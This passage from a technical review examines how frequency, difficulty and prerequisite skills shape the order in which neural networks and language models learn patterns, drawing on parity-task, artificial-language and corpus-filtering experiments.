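| 300,000 | 70–90 | 5.6 times |

If the bins cover steps 5,000 to 400,000, bins 25 to 30 contain examples that the reference run learned between about steps 100,000 and 124,000. Extra examples from bins much further ahead or behind made little difference and sometimes slowed progress. With the extra examples, the model learned many held-out expressions earlier, but its loss on each one fell about as steeply as it did without them.

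A related test replaced the answers in 5 percent of the examples with wrong ones. When the altered examples came from the group that the reference run never learned, the loss hardly changed, so at that stage correct answers to such hard problems helped the model about as little as random ones. When they came from the earliest-learned group, the model lost some of what it had learned, but then improved at about the same rate as before.

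These results are good evidence that frequency affects acquisition time, and that the size of the effect depends on what the model can already do. But ten thousand steps is only a fortieth of the full run, so the experiment would have missed any benefit from hard examples that takes longer to appear.

### Equal frequency of lengths and of expressions

Even when every length is equally frequent, each short expression occurs more often on average than each long one, because there are far fewer short expressions. Wang and colleagues describe length only as compositional depth. If length means the number of operations, an expression of length 1 has two numbers, each with 23 possible values, and one of three operations, which makes 23 × 23 × 3 = 1,587 possible expressions. Each further operation multiplies that number by at least 69. The table shows how often each expression would occur on average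 in the two datasets. It doesn't count different placements of brackets as separate expressions. Counting them would make each longer expression rarer still.

| Operations | Distinct expressions | Copies of each, equal lengths | Copies of each, L^−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,587 | 3,200 | 20,800 |
| 2 | 109,503 | 47 | 75 |
| 3 | 7.6 million | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 521 million | 0.01 | 0.004 |

Some held-out examples may also appear in the training set, although Wang and colleagues call their examples non-overlapping. They generated the two sets from separate ranges of random seeds, but different seeds can produce the same expression. If length counts operations, 5.12 million examples of length 1 must repeat the same 1,587 expressions thousands of times, and nearly all the held-out examples of length 1 would have appeared in training. The model could then have memorised the answers instead of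 learning to calculate.

Repetition may therefore explain why the model learned expressions of length 1 first, and perhaps those of length 2 second. It can't explain the order among lengths 4 to 10, since hardly any of those expressions would occur twice. The evidence that difficulty affects the order is therefore strongest at those lengths.

Frequency could still play a role if it is measured by how often examples require each skill. Suppose the model learns to carry out one operation, then to handle a second, a third and so on. Every example requires the first skill, but only examples of length 10 require the tenth. If all lengths are equally common, the first skill is therefore ten times as frequent as the tenth, and the frequency ranking again matches the order of learning. Making the skills equally frequent would require training only on expressions of length 10, and the model might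 then never learn the simpler steps.

### When the harder task is more frequent

Long expressions are not more common than short ones in either dataset, so this experiment does not test the case where frequency and difficulty predict opposite orders. Sampling each length L with probability proportional to L² would have covered that case.

Minniti and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of parity tasks. The parent task in each pair is to compute the parity of two bits, which is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 otherwise. The child task combines the parent's answer with the parity of two other bits, and its answer is 0 if both parities are 1 and 1 otherwise. The child is harder because its answer depends on more bits. The network receives the bits and a label for the task, but no information about which bits matter or which tasks are related. Minniti and colleagues varied only how frequent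 the child tasks were relative to their parents.

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

Models learned the easier task first when the two tasks were nearly equally common, but learned the harder one first in three-quarters of the pairs when it was five times as common. This fits the theory in which the time to learn a skill is its complexity divided by its frequency. Under that theory, the harder skill should be learned first if it is more common by a larger factor than it is more complex. For most of these pairs, the ratio of complexities seems to lie between 2 and 5.

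Another of their experiments suggests a much smaller effect of difficulty. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, acquisition time was almost exactly proportional to 1/frequency, and each additional level increased it by only 14 percent. By that estimate, a child twice as frequent as its parent should take a little over half as long to learn, yet only 7 of 96 such children were learned before their parents. One possible explanation is that deeper tasks were also rarer in the 60-task hierarchy, which would make the two effects hard to separate. The discrepancy leaves it uncertain exactly how much extra frequency offsets a given increase in difficulty, even for these simple tasks.

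The experiment also used multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers, on tasks far simpler than language. It shows that frequency can outweigh difficulty, but not how often it does so in ordinary text.

### Competition and dependence between skills

*Physics of Skill Learning* separately studies two ways that one skill can delay another. The skills may compete for the same parameter updates, or the second may build on the first. Either can produce the Domino effect, the paper's term for a network starting to learn one skill just as it finishes another.

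The paper's model of competition follows u_i, the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn. A skill's share of each update depends on its frequency p_i and on how much of it remains:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N₀)

Here η is an effective learning rate, the sum runs over all skills, and N₀ represents updates wasted on noise. The Domino model is the special case in which N₀ is zero and each skill is far more frequent than the next. The network then learns the skills one after another, each in time 1/η.

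If the skills were independent and each took time proportional to 1/frequency to learn, rare skills would be learned much later. The table compares the two predictions for frequencies proportional to k^−1.4, in units of the time needed to learn the most frequent skill.

| Frequency rank | Independent skills | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 100 | 631 | 100 |

Neighbouring skills are too close in frequency here for the network to learn them strictly one after another. In the model of competition, u_i^(1/p_i) is equal for all skills throughout training, where u_i is the fraction of skill i not yet learned and p_i is its frequency. When the network has learned 90 percent of the most frequent skill, it has also learned 58 percent of the second, which is 38 percent as frequent. If the second skill were a hundred times rarer than the first, the network would have learned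 only 2 percent of it by then.

If skills compete or are learned independently, networks should learn frequent skills first, and only the timing differs between the two cases. If some skills require others, the order can change. *Physics of Skill Learning* simulates a case in which skill 3 requires skill 2, which requires skill 1. The model learns them in the order 1, 2, 3, although skill 1 is the rarest and skill 3 the most frequent. But the equations assume these strict prerequisites, so the simulation shows only what would happen if networks had them.

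An experiment in the same paper tests whether a real network uses one skill to learn another. A small network received strings of 32 bits and had to compute three parities for each string: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 to 4. All three tasks were equally frequent. The network began to make progress on the third task just after it had mastered the first two.

This delay alone doesn't prove that the third task depends on the first two, since a parity of four bits is harder to learn than a parity of two. A control experiment therefore replaced the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which involves as many bits but can't build on the first two tasks. The network learned this version much later than the original. Both versions had the same frequency and were equally hard on their own, so the difference must come from the help of the first two tasks.

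The control also shows how strongly difficulty can affect learning when tasks are equally frequent. To reproduce the early part of the slow learning curve, the researchers had to give the third task a weight of 0.0045 in their equations, against 1 for the other two. The network therefore initially learned the third task as if it were about 220 times rarer than it was.

### A skill that networks learned only with broader training

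Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested what happens when the training data leave out the simpler tasks. Each input contains 64 bits, plus four switches that indicate which tasks to perform. Each switch has its own four bits. The answer is the parity of a switch's four bits when only that switch is on, and the parity of all 16 when all four switches are on.

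The composite task is extremely hard to learn directly because there are nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose 4. As in the other parity tasks, knowing only some of the bits doesn't help.

Networks with two hidden layers trained on all five tasks in equal proportion learned the four simple tasks before the composite one. Of 40 such networks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

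The composite task was five times as frequent in the narrow training as in the mixture. The successful networks typically trained on no more than about 40 million examples of it, while the unsuccessful ones trained on 2 billion and also received more updates. Making this task more frequent at the expense of its prerequisites hindered learning.

The researchers suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, which reduces a 16-bit problem to a four-bit one. In line with this, networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But even these networks did better than those trained on the composite task alone, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

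Prerequisites mattered much less in the parent and child tasks of Minniti and colleagues, where networks often learned a frequent child before its parent. This is probably because learning part of a child task already lowers surprisal. A network's average surprisal can fall to 0.81 bits before it has learned either of the child's two parities, to 0.5 bits once it has learned either one, and to zero once it has learned both. The network can therefore learn the child directly, one part at a time. At the highest child frequency, the loss curves also fitted this direct route better than a route through the parent.

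Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show equally strong effects. In language, partial knowledge often improves predictions. For example, a model that knows a noun comes next can predict better even before it knows which noun. Prerequisite skills in language may therefore more often speed up learning than be required for it, which would agree with the finding that language models usually, but not always, learn composite tasks after their components.

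### Abstract categories before local patterns

Researchers can study partial progress of this kind with an artificial language. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) created a language with four categories, M, N, P and Q, of 40 words each. Every sentence contains one word from each category, in that order. An extra word with no grammatical role appears at the beginning or end, so that a model can't rely on fixed positions.

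The language has patterns at three levels:

- The global pattern is the order M, N, P, Q.
- At the middle level, N, P and Q each divide into two halves of 20 words, and a word from the first half of N occurs only with words from the first halves of P and Q.
- At the local level, the halves of P and Q divide again into groups of 10 words, and each group of P words occurs with only one group of Q words.

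A single-layer transformer learned the broad categories first and then the restrictions within them. Its internal representations of P and Q words formed two clusters by step 24,000, four by step 69,000 and eight by step 134,000. A model could instead have started with the local patterns and later learned what they have in common, as some researchers believe children do.

The researchers then trained 100 such models and measured the probability each gave to the correct global, middle and local category when predicting the Q word. The models again learned the global category first and the local one last, as did models trained on six different orders of the categories.

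This measure partly guarantees the result. Every word in the correct local group also belongs to the correct middle and global categories, so the local group's probability cannot exceed the global category's. Even a model that learned local patterns first would reach any given probability for the global category no later than for the local group. The size of the gap between the two probabilities is more informative, since a model that has learned only the global pattern should give Q words a total probability near 1 but the correct local group only about a quarter of that.

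The word rankings give clearer evidence. At step 15,000, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word, but mixed the 10 permitted ones with the 30 that never occurred in that context. It assigned some combinations that were absent from the training text a higher probability than some that were present.

Frequencies of word pairs can't explain this. Each permitted pair of a P word and a Q word occurs in 800 of the language's 320,000 basic sentences, and each forbidden pair occurs in none. An explanation based on frequency has to use counts of abstract patterns instead. The global pattern occurs in all 320,000 sentences, each middle pattern in 160,000 and each local pattern in 80,000, so the more frequent patterns are learned first.

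But the global pattern also reduces the loss more. Knowing that a Q word comes next narrows the choice from 170 words to 40, which lowers the loss by about 2.1 bits. The middle and local restrictions each lower it by another bit, but the middle restriction helps to predict both P and Q words, while the local one helps only with Q words. Broad categories may also have been easier for these models to represent, because each word's embedding had only four numbers. Frequency, loss reduction and simplicity therefore all predict the same order, as they do for n-grams.

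Every sentence with a local pattern also follows the global pattern, so the global pattern is always at least as frequent as any local one, whatever the sentence frequencies. An experimenter could make the two almost equally frequent by using one of the four permitted sentence types for 97 percent of the text. If frequency determines the order of learning, a model should then learn that type's local pattern at about the same time as the global one. If it still learned the global pattern much earlier, the explanation would have to be loss reduction or simplicity.

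## Experiments that remove, add or repeat text in the corpus

Researchers can test how much frequency matters in natural language by comparing a model trained on an ordinary corpus with one trained on an edited version. If both runs start from the same random weights and use the remaining text in the same order, the edit is the only planned difference. This comparison gives stronger evidence than a correlation across patterns because the pattern being tested is equally difficult in both runs.

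These experiments are rarely large because each edit usually needs several training runs to average out the effect of random starting weights. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 models to test edits for 15 grammatical phenomena, using about 5,700 GPU hours even though each model had only 67 million parameters. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens, which they believe is the most in any study of this kind on grammar. In the study of OLMo 7B's factual recall, the last checkpoints had been trained on about 300 times as many tokens.

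Most of these experiments also test only the finished model. A lower final score could mean that the model needed more time or that it would never have caught up. If the score doesn't change, the edit may still have delayed learning, but the model caught up before the end of the run.

### Removing "a beautiful five days"

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective normally follows the number. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words, about one in every 5,000 utterances. They removed them all, repeated other text to keep the corpus the same length, and trained transformers on the result.

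The test consisted of 2,027 sentences that people had rated as acceptable, with phrases that didn't occur in the corpus. For each phrase, Misra and Mahowald made four faulty versions, by swapping the adjective and the number or by leaving out the article, the adjective or the number. They scored each version with

score = (1/length) × log(p_model(phrase | preceding words) / p_unigram(phrase))

Dividing by the unigram probability prevents a phrase from scoring highest just because its words are common. A model passed an item only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones.

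Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 percent of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent by treating the four comparisons as independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, and if the five scores were in random order, that phrase would come first 20 percent of the time. The 47 percent result is well above either figure. Models based on 2-grams and 4-grams passed none of the items.

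In another version of the corpus, Misra and Mahowald replaced the phrases with an impossible word order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on it passed only about 37 percent of the items on a matching test of the impossible order. So models did better on a construction with no examples than on one with more than 2,000. The faulty versions differ between the two tests, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable, but the frequency of the construction itself would predict the opposite.

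The knowledge must therefore have come from other text. To find out which text, Misra and Mahowald removed related patterns as well as the construction itself.

| Also removed | Example | Occurrences | Effect on the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any determiner with adjective, number and noun | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar with a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 | large |
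| All amounts treated as singular, including those above | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | large |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | "a beautiful" against "a five" | 571,874 | large |
| Random text, as a control | | 571,874 | smaller |

The pattern that looks most like the missing construction contributed almost nothing, while phrases like "a few plums", which have neither an adjective nor a number, contributed a lot. Researchers who want to include related text in a frequency count therefore can't choose it by surface resemblance. Removing these patterns mattered much less when the models had also seen the construction itself.

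The search for the phrases may have missed a few, since it found 17 of 18 in a final hand check. Misra and Mahowald assumed that it had missed at most 300 in the whole corpus. To test how much that many could matter, they replaced 300 of the phrases with versions in the impossible order, and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might learn more from 300 leftover examples of a real construction, with support from related text, than from 300 examples of an impossible one.

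### Filters for other grammatical patterns

Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 15 phenomena in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They removed the direct evidence for one phenomenon at a time from a collection of Wikipedia articles and retrained the models. According to Dai and colleagues, the effects were generally modest, so the models must have learned much of the grammar from sentences that didn't contain the phenomenon.

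Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested rules that some linguists think children couldn't learn from what they hear without innate knowledge. One rule determines which auxiliary verb moves to the front in questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The researchers trained models on text similar to what children encounter, with direct evidence for these rules either removed or put back at its natural rate. The table shows the accuracy of transformers trained on 50 million words, where guessing would give 50 percent.

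| Rule | Without direct evidence | With direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that a question word can't move out of | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Forming yes/no questions | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Which noun "herself" refers to | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 84.9% | 75.2% |

Yang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from direct evidence. For yes/no questions, we can learn little about indirect evidence from this result, because the models hardly learned the rule with or without direct evidence. Direct evidence made up about 0.2 percent of sentences for yes/no questions and 0.07 percent for "herself", so it may have been too rare to help.

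Editing a corpus can have side effects, as the result for "wanna" shows. The corpus contained no direct evidence for this rule, so none could be put back, yet accuracy still differed by almost ten points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the filter removed many ordinary questions and so raised the share of remaining questions that contained "wanna".

Sindlinger and colleagues found much larger effects. They removed four phenomena from corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. In models trained on the two largest corpora, accuracy on three of the four fell to about chance or below. One of the three was negative polarity items, words such as "any", "ever" and "anymore" that need a negative or similar context. Accuracy on these fell from 86 to 54 percent with the largest corpus. The test had only 100 items and each condition had one training run, but a 32-point drop is too large to be sampling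 error in the test.

Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether the models in the earlier studies really generalised, or whether the filters left enough local word combinations to keep accuracy modestly above chance. Differences in how much each study filtered may explain part of the disagreement. Patil and colleagues treated contexts such as "only" and "not" as separate phenomena and filtered them one at a time, so their models could still learn about "ever" from other contexts. Sindlinger and colleagues removed negative polarity items such as "ever" from all of these contexts at once.

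Corpus size also limits what these experiments can show, because removing the evidence for a pattern reveals little if the model doesn't learn that pattern even with the evidence present. Sindlinger and colleagues' unfiltered model, trained on 68 million tokens, scored only 34 percent on negative polarity items, which is below chance. Their test on question words has the same problem, where the unfiltered model scored 39 percent with 1.3 billion tokens and 59 percent with 5.6 billion.

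### Searching for the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which patterns might help and then test each guess. Dai and colleagues instead searched the whole corpus with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a sentence were missing from its training text. If f measures how badly the model does on a grammar test, the estimate is

change in f ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g

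Here N is the number of training sentences, g is the gradient of the loss on the sentence in question, q is the gradient of f, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The estimate is large when the parameter change that helps the model predict the sentence, adjusted for this curvature, also improves the test score.

For each of Patil's 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that matched the filter for direct evidence and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Influence functions are only approximate for neural networks, so they retrained without these sentences. For every phenomenon and all five starting points, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

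The influential sentences were mostly specific to one phenomenon. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered scores by a median of only 0.3 points. The influential sentences also tended to contain part of the relevant structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with reflexive pronouns whose subject contains a relative clause. It has the pronoun and its subject but no relative clause.

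In five phenomena with enough direct evidence for a comparison, removing 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples hurt performance less than removing the 60,000 most influential indirect ones. Because the two sets were chosen differently, this doesn't mean that an average indirect sentence is more useful than a direct one. Direct examples were over-represented among the most influential sentences, but never made up more than 34 percent of the top 60,000.

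There are two reasons to treat the median of 12 points with caution. The largest losses tended to occur in phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one where accuracy was only 31 percent before the removal. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. Missed examples would probably rank high for influence, so even if the filters missed only a small share, many of those could have been among the sentences removed.

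### Learning "ever" from other contexts

*Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few studies that tracked learning over time. The researchers saved an LSTM every 100 batches and tested it on negative polarity items in nine contexts. The contexts ranged in frequency from 10 examples per 100,000 training sentences, for simple questions such as "Did he ever do a mean thing?", to 712, for negation with "not". For each context, they counted how many examples the model had seen when it reached 95 percent of its final accuracy on that context. This count correlated with the context's frequency (0.89), so the model needed fewer examples of rarer contexts. Weber and colleagues conclude that the model could use what it had already learned.

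Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because

examples needed = frequency × time to learn

If the model learned every context at the same moment, for example after 200,000 sentences, it would have seen 20 simple questions and 1,424 negations by then. The correlation would be exactly 1, whether or not learning one context helped the model learn others. If every context needed the same number of examples, as in the quantization model, there would be no correlation. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed number of examples, but not evidence that learning one context helps with others.

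Two other features make the figure hard to interpret. Negation is more than three times as common as the next most common context, so it has a large influence on a correlation across only nine points. The model's final accuracy on simple questions, the rarest context, was only 62 percent. It therefore counted as having learned them when it reached 59 percent, although guessing would give 50 percent.

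Weber and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence because they edited the corpus. They made nine versions, each keeping the examples from one context and replacing those from the other eight with neutral sentences of the same length. The remaining context was as frequent as before, so any delay in learning it had to come from removing the others. In seven of the nine contexts, the model learned faster and reached a higher accuracy with the full corpus. The benefit, measured by combining speed and accuracy, was larger for rarer contexts (its correlation with rarity was 0.76).

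A raw count of a context therefore understates the evidence for it, and the error is greatest for rare contexts. As an illustration, suppose that an example from any other context is worth a tenth of an example from the context itself. The nine contexts together provide 1,411 examples per 100,000 sentences, so the effective counts are

simple questions: 10 + 0.1 × 1,401 ≈ 150
negation: 712 + 0.1 × 699 ≈ 782

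Negation is 71 times as frequent as simple questions by the raw count but has only about five times as much effective evidence. If the model needed the same amount of effective evidence to learn each, it would still learn negation first, but the gap would be much smaller than the raw counts suggest. Sharing evidence between related patterns would change the order only if it were uneven, for example if a rare pattern were related to many frequent ones while a more frequent pattern were related to none.

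### Inserting words that a model has never seen

Removing text always leaves some doubt about what remains, so Oba, Oseki and colleagues added text instead in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024). They invented words, inserted sentences containing them up to 100 times into 16 million words of Wikipedia, and trained a small model on the result to fill in missing words. In one of their seven tests, shown in the table with X in place of the invented word, the model had to prefer "X has devoted herself" to "X has devoted himself".

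| Evidence | Inserted sentence | Result across the seven phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "X has devoted herself" | accuracy generally rose with more insertions |
| Same structure, other words | "X is painting herself" | the model learned about half of the phenomena, more slowly |
| Other structure and words | "X judges her work" | the model rarely learned anything |

The experiments define direct evidence differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict the filtering studies. Oba and colleagues count only the test sentence, so a model could succeed by memorising it. Misra and Mahowald count any example of the construction, including examples whose other words differ from the test sentence, which Oba and colleagues would call indirect.

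The two experiments also test different kinds of knowledge. A model can learn how "a beautiful five days" works from sentences with other words, but, as with facts, it can learn that X is a woman only from sentences that mention X. A word's own frequency therefore plausibly matters more for properties peculiar to that word than for grammar in general.

Another of Oba and colleagues' tests supports the suggestion from the LongTail-Swap tests that a familiar ending can be enough for agreement. When the invented words were plausible English nouns that formed their plurals with "-s", models handled agreement correctly in 81 to 91 percent of cases without having seen the words. With an artificial tag that had no plural ending, the figure was 47 to 62 percent.

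More examples could make a model worse. To teach it that an invented verb takes an object, Oba and colleagues inserted sentences such as "every lion hunts what no prey can X", where X is the invented verb. Its object is "what", which comes earlier in the sentence, and nothing follows the verb. The more of these sentences the model was trained on, the less often it preferred the version of a test sentence with an object after the verb. Oba and colleagues think the model learned which words follow X instead of the grammatical relation.

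### Removing the sentences that state a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues also removed facts from two corpora, one of general text and one of Wikipedia. For each fact that a model trained on the full corpus had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities in the fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. Accuracy on facts with at least 10 supporting sentences fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent with general text, and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent with Wikipedia.

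Most of the effect does not show in these averages. The model trained on the full general corpus answered about 113 of the 601 questions correctly, and the filtered model got 52 of those wrong, or 46 percent. For the Wikipedia models, the filtered model got 261 wrong of the about 660 that the full model had answered correctly, or 40 percent. The averages fell so little because the filtered models correctly answered some other questions that the full models had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. For example, a model trained on little text about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

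The model still learned more than half of the known facts after the sentences most likely to state them were deleted. Like sentence counts, the filter misses facts stated across two sentences, and the model may have inferred other answers from related facts.

### Changing how often words and entities occur

Studies can also vary how often a pattern appears without removing it entirely. In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues varied how often particular verbs appeared in the training text and tested whether models inflected them correctly. According to Oba and colleagues' summary, the models learned high-frequency words better. Because the experimenters set the frequencies, this is evidence that a word's own frequency affects how well a model applies a rule to it, even though other verbs also follow the rule.

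*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* comes closest to a frequency experiment on acquisition time. The task is to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. In natural text, a few countries account for most mentions, and larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the logarithms of size and mention count have a correlation of 0.62). Choosing the country mentioned more often is therefore a reasonable guess. It fails for France and Brazil, because Brazil is larger but France is mentioned about three times as often.

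The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with 0.1 percent synthetic comparisons of entities by size. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to predict the model's choices from how often each entity had appeared so far, its position in the question and its true size. The models first favoured the more frequent entity, then the entity in a certain position, and only later the correct one. The preference for frequent entities peaked at around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, and the correct method emerged at about step 2,500.

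The researchers then resampled both the natural text and the synthetic comparisons so that each entity had roughly the same number of mentions. The frequency phase almost disappeared, and the correct method emerged earliest and became strongest. The near-disappearance of the frequency phase is partly a product of the measure, because differences in frequency can hardly predict anything when all entities are about equally frequent. The earlier emergence of the correct method doesn't have this problem, so the distribution of mentions across entities affected when the model learned the skill.

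There are at least two possible reasons. Equalizing the frequencies adds examples of rare countries, so the model may learn their sizes sooner. It also stops guessing by familiarity from working, so learning the correct method helps the model more. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one, counting how often the text requires the skill would not reveal the effect.

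OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained without added comparisons, went through the same phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared for every task and model size. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to small models, but the researchers didn't change the frequencies in the OLMo-2 corpus.

### Copies and varied examples

The same number of examples can also provide different amounts of evidence, depending on how much the examples differ. Misra and Mahowald tested this by dividing their 2,448 phrases into two halves of 1,224. One half used many different adjectives, numbers and nouns, while the other repeated a smaller set. They trained separate models on each half and repeated the test for each of the three positions alone.

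Models trained on the more varied half gave higher scores to new examples of the construction, except when only the variety of numbers differed. Both halves had the same raw count, so the count can't explain the difference, which most likely comes from the variety itself. However, the less varied half didn't consist of exact copies, so the experiment doesn't measure how much less a model learns from a duplicate than from a paraphrase.

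Each additional copy of a sentence should teach a model less than the one before. When a model assigns probability p to the correct token, the gradient that raises that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a sentence the model already predicts well changes it very little. If each exposure halves the remaining error on a sentence, and the amount learned is proportional to the error just before that exposure, then the first exposure contributes 1 unit, the second half a unit and the third a quarter. The total can't exceed 2 units, however many copies the corpus contains.

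| How a pattern reaches 100 occurrences | Total learning |
|---|---|
| One sentence, 100 times | 2 units |
| Ten different sentences, 10 times each | 20 units |
| 100 different sentences | 100 units |

The real differences are probably smaller. A model partly forgets a sentence between copies, so later copies contribute more than calculated here. Different examples of one pattern also make each other easier to predict, so 100 sentences would contribute less than 100 units. But copies have another disadvantage, because a model can predict them by memorising their exact wording without learning the pattern.

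Training for several passes over a corpus also repeats its text. Misra and Mahowald trained for up to 20 passes, so the 2,448 phrases could have appeared almost 49,000 times in total during training. A single pass over 49,000 different examples would give a model about as many exposures, but probably much more evidence about which words the construction allows.
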